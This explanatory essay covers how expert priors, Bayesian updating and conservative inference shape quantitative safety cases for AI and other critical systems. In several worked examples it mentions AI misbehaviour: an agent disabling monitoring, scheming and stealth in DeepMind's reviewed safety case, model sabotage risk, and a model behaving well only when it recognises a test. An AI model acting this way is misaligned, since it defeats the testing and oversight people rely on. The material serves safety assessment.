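# Eliciting and Auditing the Expert Priors Used in Quantitative AI Safety Arguments

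## How expert judgment enters a quantitative safety argument

A quantitative safety argument uses probabilities to argue that a technology is safe enough to use. Engineers have long made such arguments for nuclear plants and aircraft, and since about 2024 AI developers and government institutes have been working out how to make them for AI systems. Some of the probabilities come from tests. Experts have to estimate the others, because no test is adequate when a failure is too rare to turn up, has never happened, or would be too dangerous to provoke.

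A prior is the probability, or distribution of probabilities, that a person assigns before seeing the evidence under discussion. Elicitation turns an expert's beliefs into stated probabilities. The American nuclear risk assessments known as NUREG-1150 used formal elicitation for quantities that neither experiment nor analysis could determine. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites that precedent but cautions that, although a good procedure makes a judgment transparent, repeatable and less prone to bias, there is no objectively existing prior for it to recover.

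### Safety cases and leaf claims

These arguments usually take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that adopted it later. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case needs an argument, evidence, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough", so having run the best available tests does not count.

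A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "deploying this AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and repeatedly divides it into narrower claims until each remaining claim can rest directly on evidence or judgment. These remaining claims are called leaf claims.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) work through a hypothetical branch of this kind, which claims that if an AI system enables a new type of cyberattack, the developer will notice and take the system offline within seven days. Two of the leaf claims beneath it are that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, and that the developer switches the system off within a day of learning that its safety claim no longer holds. Some leaf claims in AI safety cases are easy to settle, such as whether the model scored below a set baseline on an evaluation. The switch-off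 claim is harder because somebody has to forecast whether executives would follow the emergency protocol when following it costs the company money.

Feakins and his co-authors doubt that AI safety cases have kept what made engineering safety cases work. They say an engineering safety case is developed alongside the system from design to decommissioning, while AI developers tend to write theirs at the end and base it on the absence of bad test results. If they are right, AI safety arguments depend more on their priors, because AI developers have less to base them on than an aircraft engineer, whose initial confidence can draw on years of design decisions made for safety.

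### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a prior in light of evidence. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new AI agent tends to disable monitoring that gets in its way. Before any testing, a safety researcher puts the chance at 10%. The company then places the agent in tempting situations, and it behaves well in all of them.

How reassuring that is depends on two more numbers. Say that an agent with the tendency would still pass 40% of the time, because the situations were too mild or because it recognised a test. Say that an agent without the tendency would pass 95% of the time, the rest being false alarms. Now imagine 1,000 such agents. A hundred have the tendency, and 40 of them pass. Nine hundred lack it, and 855 of them pass. So 895 agents pass, and 40 of the 895, or 4.5%, are dangerous. That 4.5% is the posterior, the probability that results from updating the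 prior on the evidence. In symbols, with D for "has the tendency":

P(D | pass) = P(pass | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(pass | D) × P(D) + P(pass | not D) × P(not D)]

Changing only the prior changes the answer a lot. A colleague who started at 1% ends at 0.4%, while a sceptic who started at 50% ends at 30%. They watched the same test and agree on how good it is, but their conclusions differ by a factor of about 70. A stronger test would narrow the gap, but strong tests are hard to get when failures are rare.

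Barrett and colleagues point out that a claim with a high posterior may look well supported after testing simply because its author already believed it, so they recommend looking at the difference between posterior and prior. In the example, the test raised the researcher's confidence that the agent lacks the tendency from 90% to 95.5%, a difference of 5.5 percentage points.

The 40% and the 95% are judgments too. Six outside reviewers faced this problem when they examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer never intended. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they asked whether the test results would be more expected if each claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison Bayes' rule uses. In their main text they gave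 verbal grades from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation" instead of numbers, partly because the likelihoods were "highly subjective" and partly because the tests overlapped. They graded the stealth tests as "moderate" support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but "weak" support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real deployment, which the safety argument depended on.

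### Four places where judgment enters

Expert judgment most familiarly enters as a distribution over a failure rate. An assessor rarely has a single rate in mind, so they state a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate is. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) gives the example of a vision component that detects cones. In testing it found 2,334 and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. Those counts give a Beta distribution (a standard curve for unknown proportions) with nearly all its weight between about 94.8% and 96.4%. The starting assumption barely affects this curve, since it weighs about as much as two observations against 2,440 real ones. Judgment is still needed because the counts describe the test images, and nobody knows exactly how well those images represent the road. The paper therefore widens the curve by hand,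 and how much to widen it is a matter of opinion, even with thousands of data points.

Judgment also enters as the probability that a leaf claim is true. For their seven-day branch, Barrett and colleagues assume, purely for illustration, probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for its three leaf claims. They also assign probabilities to the side-claims that link evidence to conclusion, then multiply all the probabilities as if they were independent, which gives 0.2 for the branch. A more cautious rule, which adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one, gives zero. For the product to reach 95% for this small part of the argument, each of its seven components would need a probability of about 99.3%. At 97% each, the product falls to 81%, and many experts may not be able to distinguish 97% confidence from 99.3%. In one set of interviews that the paper cites, 13 of 19 practitioners took a negative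 view of numerical confidence methods and one took a positive view. Even the designers of the method that Barrett and colleagues applied advise using its combined figures only for comparisons, such as which of two arguments is stronger.

A step-by-step harm scenario requires many expert judgments. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the frequency with which a chain of events starts, times the probability that it runs to completion, times the harm if it does. Suppose 20 criminal groups each attempt ten AI-assisted attacks a year. An attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25%, so 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. An expert who overstates each of the three probabilities by half would get more than three times that figure,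 because the errors multiply. The method therefore asks experts for a best guess and a range for each parameter, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation) to produce a spread of possible damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, presents nine such models of cyberattacks. Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how AI would change the parameters of one of them.

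The last way expert judgment enters is as a verbal rating, which is easy to miss because it contains no number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the catastrophic risk posed by the company's own Claude models, rated the risk of sabotage by those models "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The first claim in its sabotage argument, headed "Prior expectations", covers experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates. The argument therefore has an openly labelled prior, but its final rating is a phrase. By August the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can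 tell from these ratings that the company's estimate of the risk rose, but not whether it doubled or grew twentyfold.

Verbal labels are sometimes a reasonable choice. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) accept that precise figures are sometimes not feasible, and describe a middle option in which each label corresponds to a numerical score or band. Their example is the British government's National Risk Register, which plots categories of impact against categories of likelihood. Without a band, "very low" can mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another, and no later event could show that either had misread it.

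### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

People often confuse the two probabilities in a claim like "We are 95% sure that the chance of serious harm this year is below 1%." The 1% describes the system, while the 95% describes the argument or the people making it.

Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow. If past forecasts of sun have been right 19 times out of 20, and the record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can claim 95% confidence. That figure describes how reliable the forecaster's predictions of sun have been, and is separate from any probability given in the forecast itself.

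Both numbers matter when deciding whether to release the system. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the argument is sound and the chance of harm is at most 1%. If the argument is wrong, suppose the chance of harm is 30%. The overall chance of harm could then be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 2.5%. More than half of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A developer can justify more confidence by making a weaker claim. For example, "the chance of damage above a stated sum is at most a given percentage" is easier to defend than "the system poses no cyber risk," which deserves little confidence.

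A claim can also have the inner number without the outer one, a stated confidence in the claim. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a trial safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The top-level claim has a target of 1 in 10,000. The team recorded, as an open doubt about its own case, that it had neither derived this number nor assessed its confidence in the claim. Until somebody does that work, "1 in 10,000" may not be much more informative than "very low", even though it looks far more exact.

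### Calibration and the Brier score

An expert is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 80% happen about 80% of the time. If only 60% of them happen, the expert is overconfident. Checking this requires many predictions, because one failed prediction at 80% is weak evidence of overconfidence.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability estimates as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an expert gives 80% to each of five events and four of them happen, the squared error is 0.04 for each hit and 0.64 for the miss, for an average of 0.16. An expert who gave 100% to all five would score 0.20, because the larger penalty for the miss outweighs the improvement on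 the four hits. Experts also score better when they distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. Someone who gave 90% to the four events that happened and 10% to the one that did not would score 0.01, far better than the first expert, even though the first expert was perfectly calibrated.

None of this helps much with catastrophes. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster from a given type of AI system at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, they disagree by a factor of a hundred. Yet even if the more worried expert is right, there is a 98% chance that 20 such systems will run for a year without a disaster. Both experts would then have Brier scores of practically zero. If a disaster did happen, both would score almost exactly 1 on that prediction. It would take thousands of system-years to show which expert was closer to the truth, and developers replace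 AI models within months. Murray and colleagues concede that the shortage of data on realised harm makes their risk models hard to validate, with biological weapons a partial exception because the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound.

Nobody can score experts directly on the probabilities that matter most. Their priors have to be judged by how well they estimate similar quantities whose true values eventually become known, and people can dispute how similar those quantities are. An outsider also needs a way to check a particular prior without waiting for the disaster. At present, the people who state the prior have often also built the system. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case gave this as a reason for outside review, because confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can affect the quality of the argument when developers write their own safety cases.

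## How much the prior decides when failures are rare

Suppose an AI system must fail less than once in 10,000 uses, and it has passed all 1,000 of its tests. People's confidence that it meets the target should then depend mostly on how confident they were before the tests.

### Two assessors and one clean test record

Call the unknown failure rate p. As a prior for p, the Beta distribution Beta(a, b) gives each possible rate a weight proportional to

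p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

If the tests are independent and each has the same chance p of failing, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this chance, so the exponents of (1 − p) add up:

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−1)

This is the curve for Beta(a, b + n), so each clean test simply adds one to b. When a is 1, the probability that the failure rate lies below a limit x also has a simple form:

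P(p < x) = 1 − (1 − x)^(b+n)

An agnostic assessor starts from Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After the 1,000 clean tests, this assessor is about 9.5% sure (1 − 0.9999^1,001) that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A confident assessor who starts from Beta(1, 9999) is 63% sure of this before any test and 67% sure after the same 1,000 tests.

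The agnostic assessor would need 9,998 clean tests to reach the point where the confident one started. The confident prior therefore counts for about ten times as much as the real testing. Years of experience with similar systems might justify that, or it might be wishful thinking. The test record would be the same in either case. The agnostic assessor should put the probability of at least one failure in the next 10,000 uses at 91%, while the confident assessor should put it at 48%.

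The tests provide so little evidence because a bad system could easily pass them. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses, ten times the permitted rate, has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. A single failure would have been much more informative, lowering the confident assessor's probability that the system meets the permitted rate from 63% to about 30%. The two assessors would nearly agree after 30,000 clean tests, when they would be 95% and 98% sure.

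The uniform prior puts the odds against the system meeting its target at 9,999 to 1 before anyone has tested it. Competent engineers designed the system to meet that target, so these odds are a strong opinion rather than a neutral starting point.

Self-driving cars show the same effect with realistic numbers. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculated how many miles without a fatality would give 95% confidence that such cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The classical calculation gives 275 million miles, and a uniform prior gives almost the same answer. They also used a cautious method that assumes the worst prior compatible with a stated belief. Under that method, an assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles, while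 one who was 10% sure would need 476 million.

### The limits of testing

Testing can overcome the prior when the target is modest. Starting from a uniform prior, about 3,000 clean tests give 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, provided that the tests resemble real use. A target ten times stricter needs about ten times as many tests, and safety-critical targets can be extremely strict. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours for civil aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider this excessive, since it still allows about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

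Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, calculates how long it would take to test for such a target. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would have to wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure on a single machine, or 114 years with 10,000 machines running at once, and one failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

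Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that testers have already found and fixed. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from six programs. In one of them, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. Under the model, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

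Littlewood and Strigini explain why fixing bugs improves a program's reliability more and more slowly. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures, and removing each of them helps only slightly. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to be highly confident that it hasn't except another long run without failures. The same problem arises when a developer retrains an AI model after an incident, because the old test results came from a different model. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining test results with other kinds of evidence helps, but that no existing method could validate ultra-high reliability in complex software.

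### Combining the probabilities of leaf claims

One way to try to get around this limit is to rest a safety case on many separate claims, each easier to support, but the claims are then difficult to combine. The seven-day shutdown example of Barrett and colleagues, a fragment of a larger safety case, has seven components: three leaf claims, three side-claims that each link a leaf claim to its evidence, and one side-claim that the three leaf claims together are enough.

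The product rule multiplies the seven probabilities. The more cautious rule, called the sum of doubts, adds up the doubt about each component (one minus its probability) to give a lower limit:

P(claim) ≥ 1 − ((1 − P₁) + (1 − P₂) + … + (1 − P₇))

Like the product, this rule requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, because a 95% target leaves five percentage points of doubt, or about 0.7 for each of the seven components. The whole safety case is much larger than this fragment, so its components would need even higher confidence.

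The product rule assumes that the components are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. Barrett and colleagues doubt this, since the same staff and budget may support detection, revision of the safety case and shutdown. The sum of doubts does not require independence, although they describe it as doing so. The chance that at least one component is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the components are related. With seven components at 97% each, the chance that all are true is therefore at least 79%. It is 81% if the components are independent, and as high as 97% if they are always all true or all false together.

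Under both rules, every extra claim that is at all uncertain lowers the total, so a team that states its assumptions scores worse than one that leaves them unstated.

### Whether the combined figures can be trusted

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA report that became a journal article in 2017, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments, which include safety arguments. They changed a few inputs in the inventors' own examples to look for absurd results, and found some for nine of the methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third's example did not suit this test.

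Graydon and Holloway tested one method on a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence for every hazard, the overall safety claim scored 0.80. When they made the evidence for one hazard very poor, the score fell only to 0.77, which was still acceptable under the method. They then relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence about its behaviour had not changed, but the score dropped to 0.08. In a test of another method, they cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 85% to 0.1%. Confidence in the system's safety fell from 89% to 86%, although someone who completely distrusts the hazard list has little reason to believe that the system is safe.

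Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that any of the methods worked. They found an experiment and a survey. The experiment, with 31 master's students, used the same data to set up a method and to judge it. In the survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a different method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should use these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service until there is much stronger evidence that they work.

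Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, the approach that Barrett and colleagues applied. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) emphasises rigorous checking of evidence and reasoning, along with a deliberate search for "defeaters", which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. Reviewers calculate probabilities only after the argument has passed those checks. In its current form, set out by Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, the approach no longer recommends the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because both largely ignore how the claims relate to each other. Assessors now choose a rule to suit the relationship. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the choice with three claims held at 90%, 85% and 80%:

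| How the three claims support the conclusion | Rule | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, relationship unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Chain of conditional probabilities | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average | 85% |
| Their support overlaps completely | Highest of the three | 90% |
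| Each independently addresses the whole risk | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

The chain uses two further estimates, 89% for the second claim if the first is true and 95% for the third if both are. The experts' figures for the three claims are the same throughout the table, but the remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150. The choice of rule is also an expert judgment, and it can affect the result more than the probabilities do.

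Even under the new rules, the seven-day fragment still requires about 99.3% in each component. Its steps form a chain, since shutdown matters only after somebody has detected the attack and revised the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby note that multiplying the estimates is exactly right if each one already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

They reply to Graydon and Holloway that most of the absurd results come from applying numbers to arguments that should already have failed. A reviewer would reject a case with one hopeless claim among twenty, or one with a hazard list that nobody believes. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the hazard list. In the second example, this makes confidence in safety 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and close to zero when the list is worthless.

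This deals with the extreme examples better than the moderate ones. A claim held at 70% might well pass the first review, and averaging it with nineteen claims at 99% still gives more than 97%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the individual figures to reveal the weak claim, but somebody has to look beyond the total to see them. In one of their own examples, adding a second source of favourable evidence leaves them less confident than testing alone did. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an independent analysis gives 90%, which combine to 99.5%. They then multiply by 90% confidence that the two methods really are independent and sufficient, which gives 89.5%. The rule for completely overlapping evidence would have kept the figure at 95%.

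Graydon and Holloway had also asked for evidence on whether different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, whether acceptable variations in how someone writes the argument leave the figure roughly unchanged, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby answer with derivations and worked examples, which cannot settle these questions. They recommend the numbers as a supplement to logical review, for instance to decide where more work is worthwhile, and the evidence supports little more than that.

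### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Some safety arguments end with a probability so small that it seems to make the prior irrelevant. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why it doesn't. A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the overall risk is

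P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The overall risk can never be lower than the last term. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The last term is then one in a million, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Refining the report's calculations hardly helps, because lowering an estimate from one in a million to one in a billion would only halve the overall risk.

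A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as top journals are. They also examine a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, which put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

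Critics found a flaw in the safety argument for that collider. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but nobody could have observed a history in which the Earth had not survived. Nobody corrected this until the collider had been running for five years. The corrected analysis still supported the original conclusion, putting the risk below one in a trillion per year.

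Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is already close to zero, the true risk can hardly be much lower. This is their reply to the objection that a flaw could just as well mean a lower risk. Their point holds even if their own reasoning is doubtful. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion is right, the overall risk is still about one in ten million.

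Independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Physicists used a similar approach to argue that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. They first argued that any black holes it created would evaporate. If that was wrong, stable black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and natural collisions would already have revealed the danger. If that was wrong too, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind that analysis spoke of a probability below 10^−40. The overall risk can be that low only if the chance that all the arguments fail and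 disaster follows is also below 10^−40, and no record of past scientific work could support such a claim.

The hardest number to estimate is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be bold to assume this without further argument, but someone who found the disaster far-fetched before reading any safety report could easily choose a much lower number, because the choice largely reflects their prior. If a developer argues that its AI model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, somebody likewise has to judge how likely serious harm would be if that argument were wrong.

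## Arguing from partial and worst-case priors

The two assessors who reached such different conclusions from 1,000 clean tests started from a complete Beta curve, but few experts could defend a whole curve. An engineer may have good grounds for being 90% sure that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, but no idea how to spread that 90% over the rates between zero and 1 in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that people often fill such gaps with a mathematically convenient curve, and that this choice can strongly affect the conclusion when testing finds few or no failures.

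In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial prior, such as "90% sure the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000". Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses whichever of them gives the least confidence after the tests.

### Sizewell B and the first version of the method

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, partly in response to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The reactor's protection software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 times the plant needed it, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted that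 figure. At one stage, people seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true.

Bishop and his co-authors checked whether this reasoning can work. Suppose an expert believes that the failure rate is below y, with doubt x. On the most pessimistic reading, the rate is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure the next time is then

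y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

An expert who believes that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would have to be 99.91% sure of that belief to justify treating the rate as 1 in 1,000. The reasoning is therefore nearly useless before any testing. It improves quickly with testing, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one test. An expert who is 99% sure that the rate is below 1 in 2,000 can claim a rate of about 1 in 95 before testing and about 1 in 1,750 after 50 tests without a failure.

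### Deriving the worst case

Safety targets usually concern confidence in a limit. Suppose an expert gives probability θ that the failure rate p is at most ε, and the target is a looser limit b. The system then passes n independent tests. By Bayes' rule,

P(p ≤ b | n clean tests) = A ÷ (A + B)

Here A is the total prior weight on rates up to b, after multiplying the weight on each rate p by (1 − p)^n, the chance of passing all n tests at that rate. B is the same total for rates above b. The worst prior makes A as small as possible and B as large as possible.

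The expert's belief fixes a weight of θ somewhere between zero and ε. In that range, a system with a failure rate of exactly ε is the least likely to pass, so the worst prior puts all of θ there. The remaining 1 − θ lies above ε. Any of it between ε and b would count towards A, so the worst prior puts all of it above b. Among the systems that miss the target, those that only just miss it are the most likely to pass, so this weight goes immediately above b. The lowest possible confidence is therefore

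θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

In other words, good systems are no better than the expert promised, and bad ones are as hard to detect as possible.

Zhao and his co-authors use θ = 0.9, ε = 1 in 10,000 and b = 1 in 1,000 for self-driving vehicles in restricted settings such as farms. With these values, a good system has a 90.5% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and a bad one has a 36.8% chance. Multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.814 and 0.037, so passing all 1,000 raises confidence that the system is good from 90% to 95.7%. Reaching 95% takes about 830 tests without a failure, compared with about 3,000 for a uniform prior, and reaching 99% takes about 2,660.

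Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the assessor's beliefs are the stated constraints, and that the two-point prior is only the most pessimistic interpretation of them. The assessor therefore doesn't have to believe that only two failure rates are possible.

The formula works only if b is larger than ε. An expert who has vouched only for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can never use clean tests to support a rate of 1 in 20,000, because every good system might have a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues consider two ways around this. The expert could add a belief about a much lower rate, but experts are very poor at estimating such extremes. Or the expert could give a probability that the system has no faults. That might be reasonable for a simple, formally verified program,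 but it would be hard to defend for a large neural network.

### Self-driving cars

This formula produced the earlier self-driving car figures of 69 million miles for an assessor with 90% prior confidence and 476 million for one with 10%. An assessor with 50% confidence would need about 273 million miles, almost the same as in the classical calculation. The method therefore reduces the testing needed only for assessors who were already fairly confident.

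Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that such confidence could come from adding a simple backup that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify this backup by conventional methods, though they cannot yet prove that a machine-learning system is correctly designed.

A single death changes the result drastically, because the worst prior then moves the weight on good cars from ε down to the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible. A death would be almost impossible for a car that good, so it is strong evidence that the car is bad. The lowest possible rate is another expert judgment, and it affects the result only after a death. The 2020 paper sets it at one death per 10^15 miles. At that setting, if a company's cars had a fatal accident just after reaching 69 million miles, they would need about 1.5 billion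 more fatality-free miles to restore 95% confidence in the same limit. If the lowest possible rate were one death per 10^12 miles, they would need about 850 million.

If the assessor sets no lower limit, one failure reduces worst-case confidence to zero, and later successes cannot restore it. Salako and Muhammad found the same pattern when predicting whether software will handle its next tasks without failing. Some complain that this is too harsh, but they reply that the assessor's stated beliefs are too weak to support higher confidence.

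### No prior is worst for every question

An assessor might also want to know the chance that the system fails on its next use. Zhao and his co-authors show that reusing the worst-case prior from the confidence calculation can make this estimate too optimistic.

Suppose the system in the worked example has passed only 100 tests. The worst prior for confidence gives bad systems a failure rate just above 1 in 1,000, because those systems pass most easily. It yields 90.8% confidence that the system meets the limit, and a chance of about 1 in 5,500 that the next use fails. The worst prior for the next use gives bad systems a failure rate of about 1 in 95. They are less likely to pass the tests, but those that pass fail far more often in use. The chance that the next use fails is then about 1 in 2,000, nearly three times as high. Using the first prior for both quantities would therefore understate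 the risk on the next use. Using the second for both would overstate the guaranteed confidence, giving 96.2% when the stated beliefs guarantee only 90.8%.

Salako and Muhammad call this kind of conservatism "relative, not absolute". The "collections" in their title are sets of Bayesian calculations, with one calculation for each prior that fits the assessor's beliefs. Salako and Muhammad give a general solution for the chance that a system gets through a given number of future uses without failure. The solution works with any number of stated intervals of failure rates, whether or not the system has failed before.

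They also compare partial priors with the uniform prior. An assessor who starts from the uniform prior needs 4,602 clean tests to be about 99% sure that the next 46 uses will succeed. If the assessor keeps only the uniform prior's total weight for each of three intervals of failure rates (below 1 in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000), the same confidence requires 46,861 clean tests in the worst case. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads its weight within those intervals. As the assessor specifies more and narrower intervals, the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

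### Evidence from an earlier version or another place

Developers often want to count tests of an earlier version or from another setting as evidence. The 2020 paper considers a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality in one city and is about to start driving in another. The assessor adds a belief, held with probability φ, that the car is no more dangerous in the new city. The same calculation applies to a software update.

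| Confidence that the new city is no worse (φ) | Further fatality-free miles needed there |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the car needs more than twice as many miles in the new city as it did in the old one. The assessor had a strong prior about the old city but believes only that the new one is probably no worse. A very long record in the old city can even increase the miles needed in the new one, because the record suggests that the car is almost perfect in the old city, and the worst-case prior places the assessor's doubt about the move in that case.

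Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the idea to a car that has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate in each season and a belief that summer is no worse than winter. The winter evidence then helps, but only up to a limit set by those beliefs, however long the record is. In their example, dangerous conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and they use this to justify 90% confidence that summer is no worse. The two percentages support the direction of the claim, but they don't determine the 90% figure, which someone had to choose.

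Such a belief would be harder to defend for a retrained AI model. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), reusing data from earlier versions of machine-learning software is likely to be infeasible because people cannot explain the models well enough. A steady record of improvement does not solve this problem. The rate at which human safety drivers take over from self-driving cars has tended to fall over time, but Zhao and his co-authors argue that one bad update could reverse the trend before anyone noticed. The rate also depends on the drivers, who may trust a better car too much and miss some of its mistakes.

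### When the tests differ from real use

The derivation assumes that tests are independent and that each has the same chance of failure as a real use. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt independence. Results might cluster, for example, because the tests are unrepresentatively easy or because the testers' checks miss failures. If the assessor allows any chance of clustering, worst-case confidence rises as failure-free tests accumulate, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero.

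A simplified version of the worked example shows the same pattern. Suppose that one percentage point of the expert's 10% doubt is the probability of a bad system that the tests could never catch. Confidence peaks at about 98% after some 4,500 clean tests, then falls to 97% after 10,000 and 82% after 30,000. Confidence falls because even a system that fails only once in 10,000 uses would have just a 5% chance of passing all 30,000 tests, while the undetectable bad system would be certain to pass them. An AI model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could produce this kind of record.

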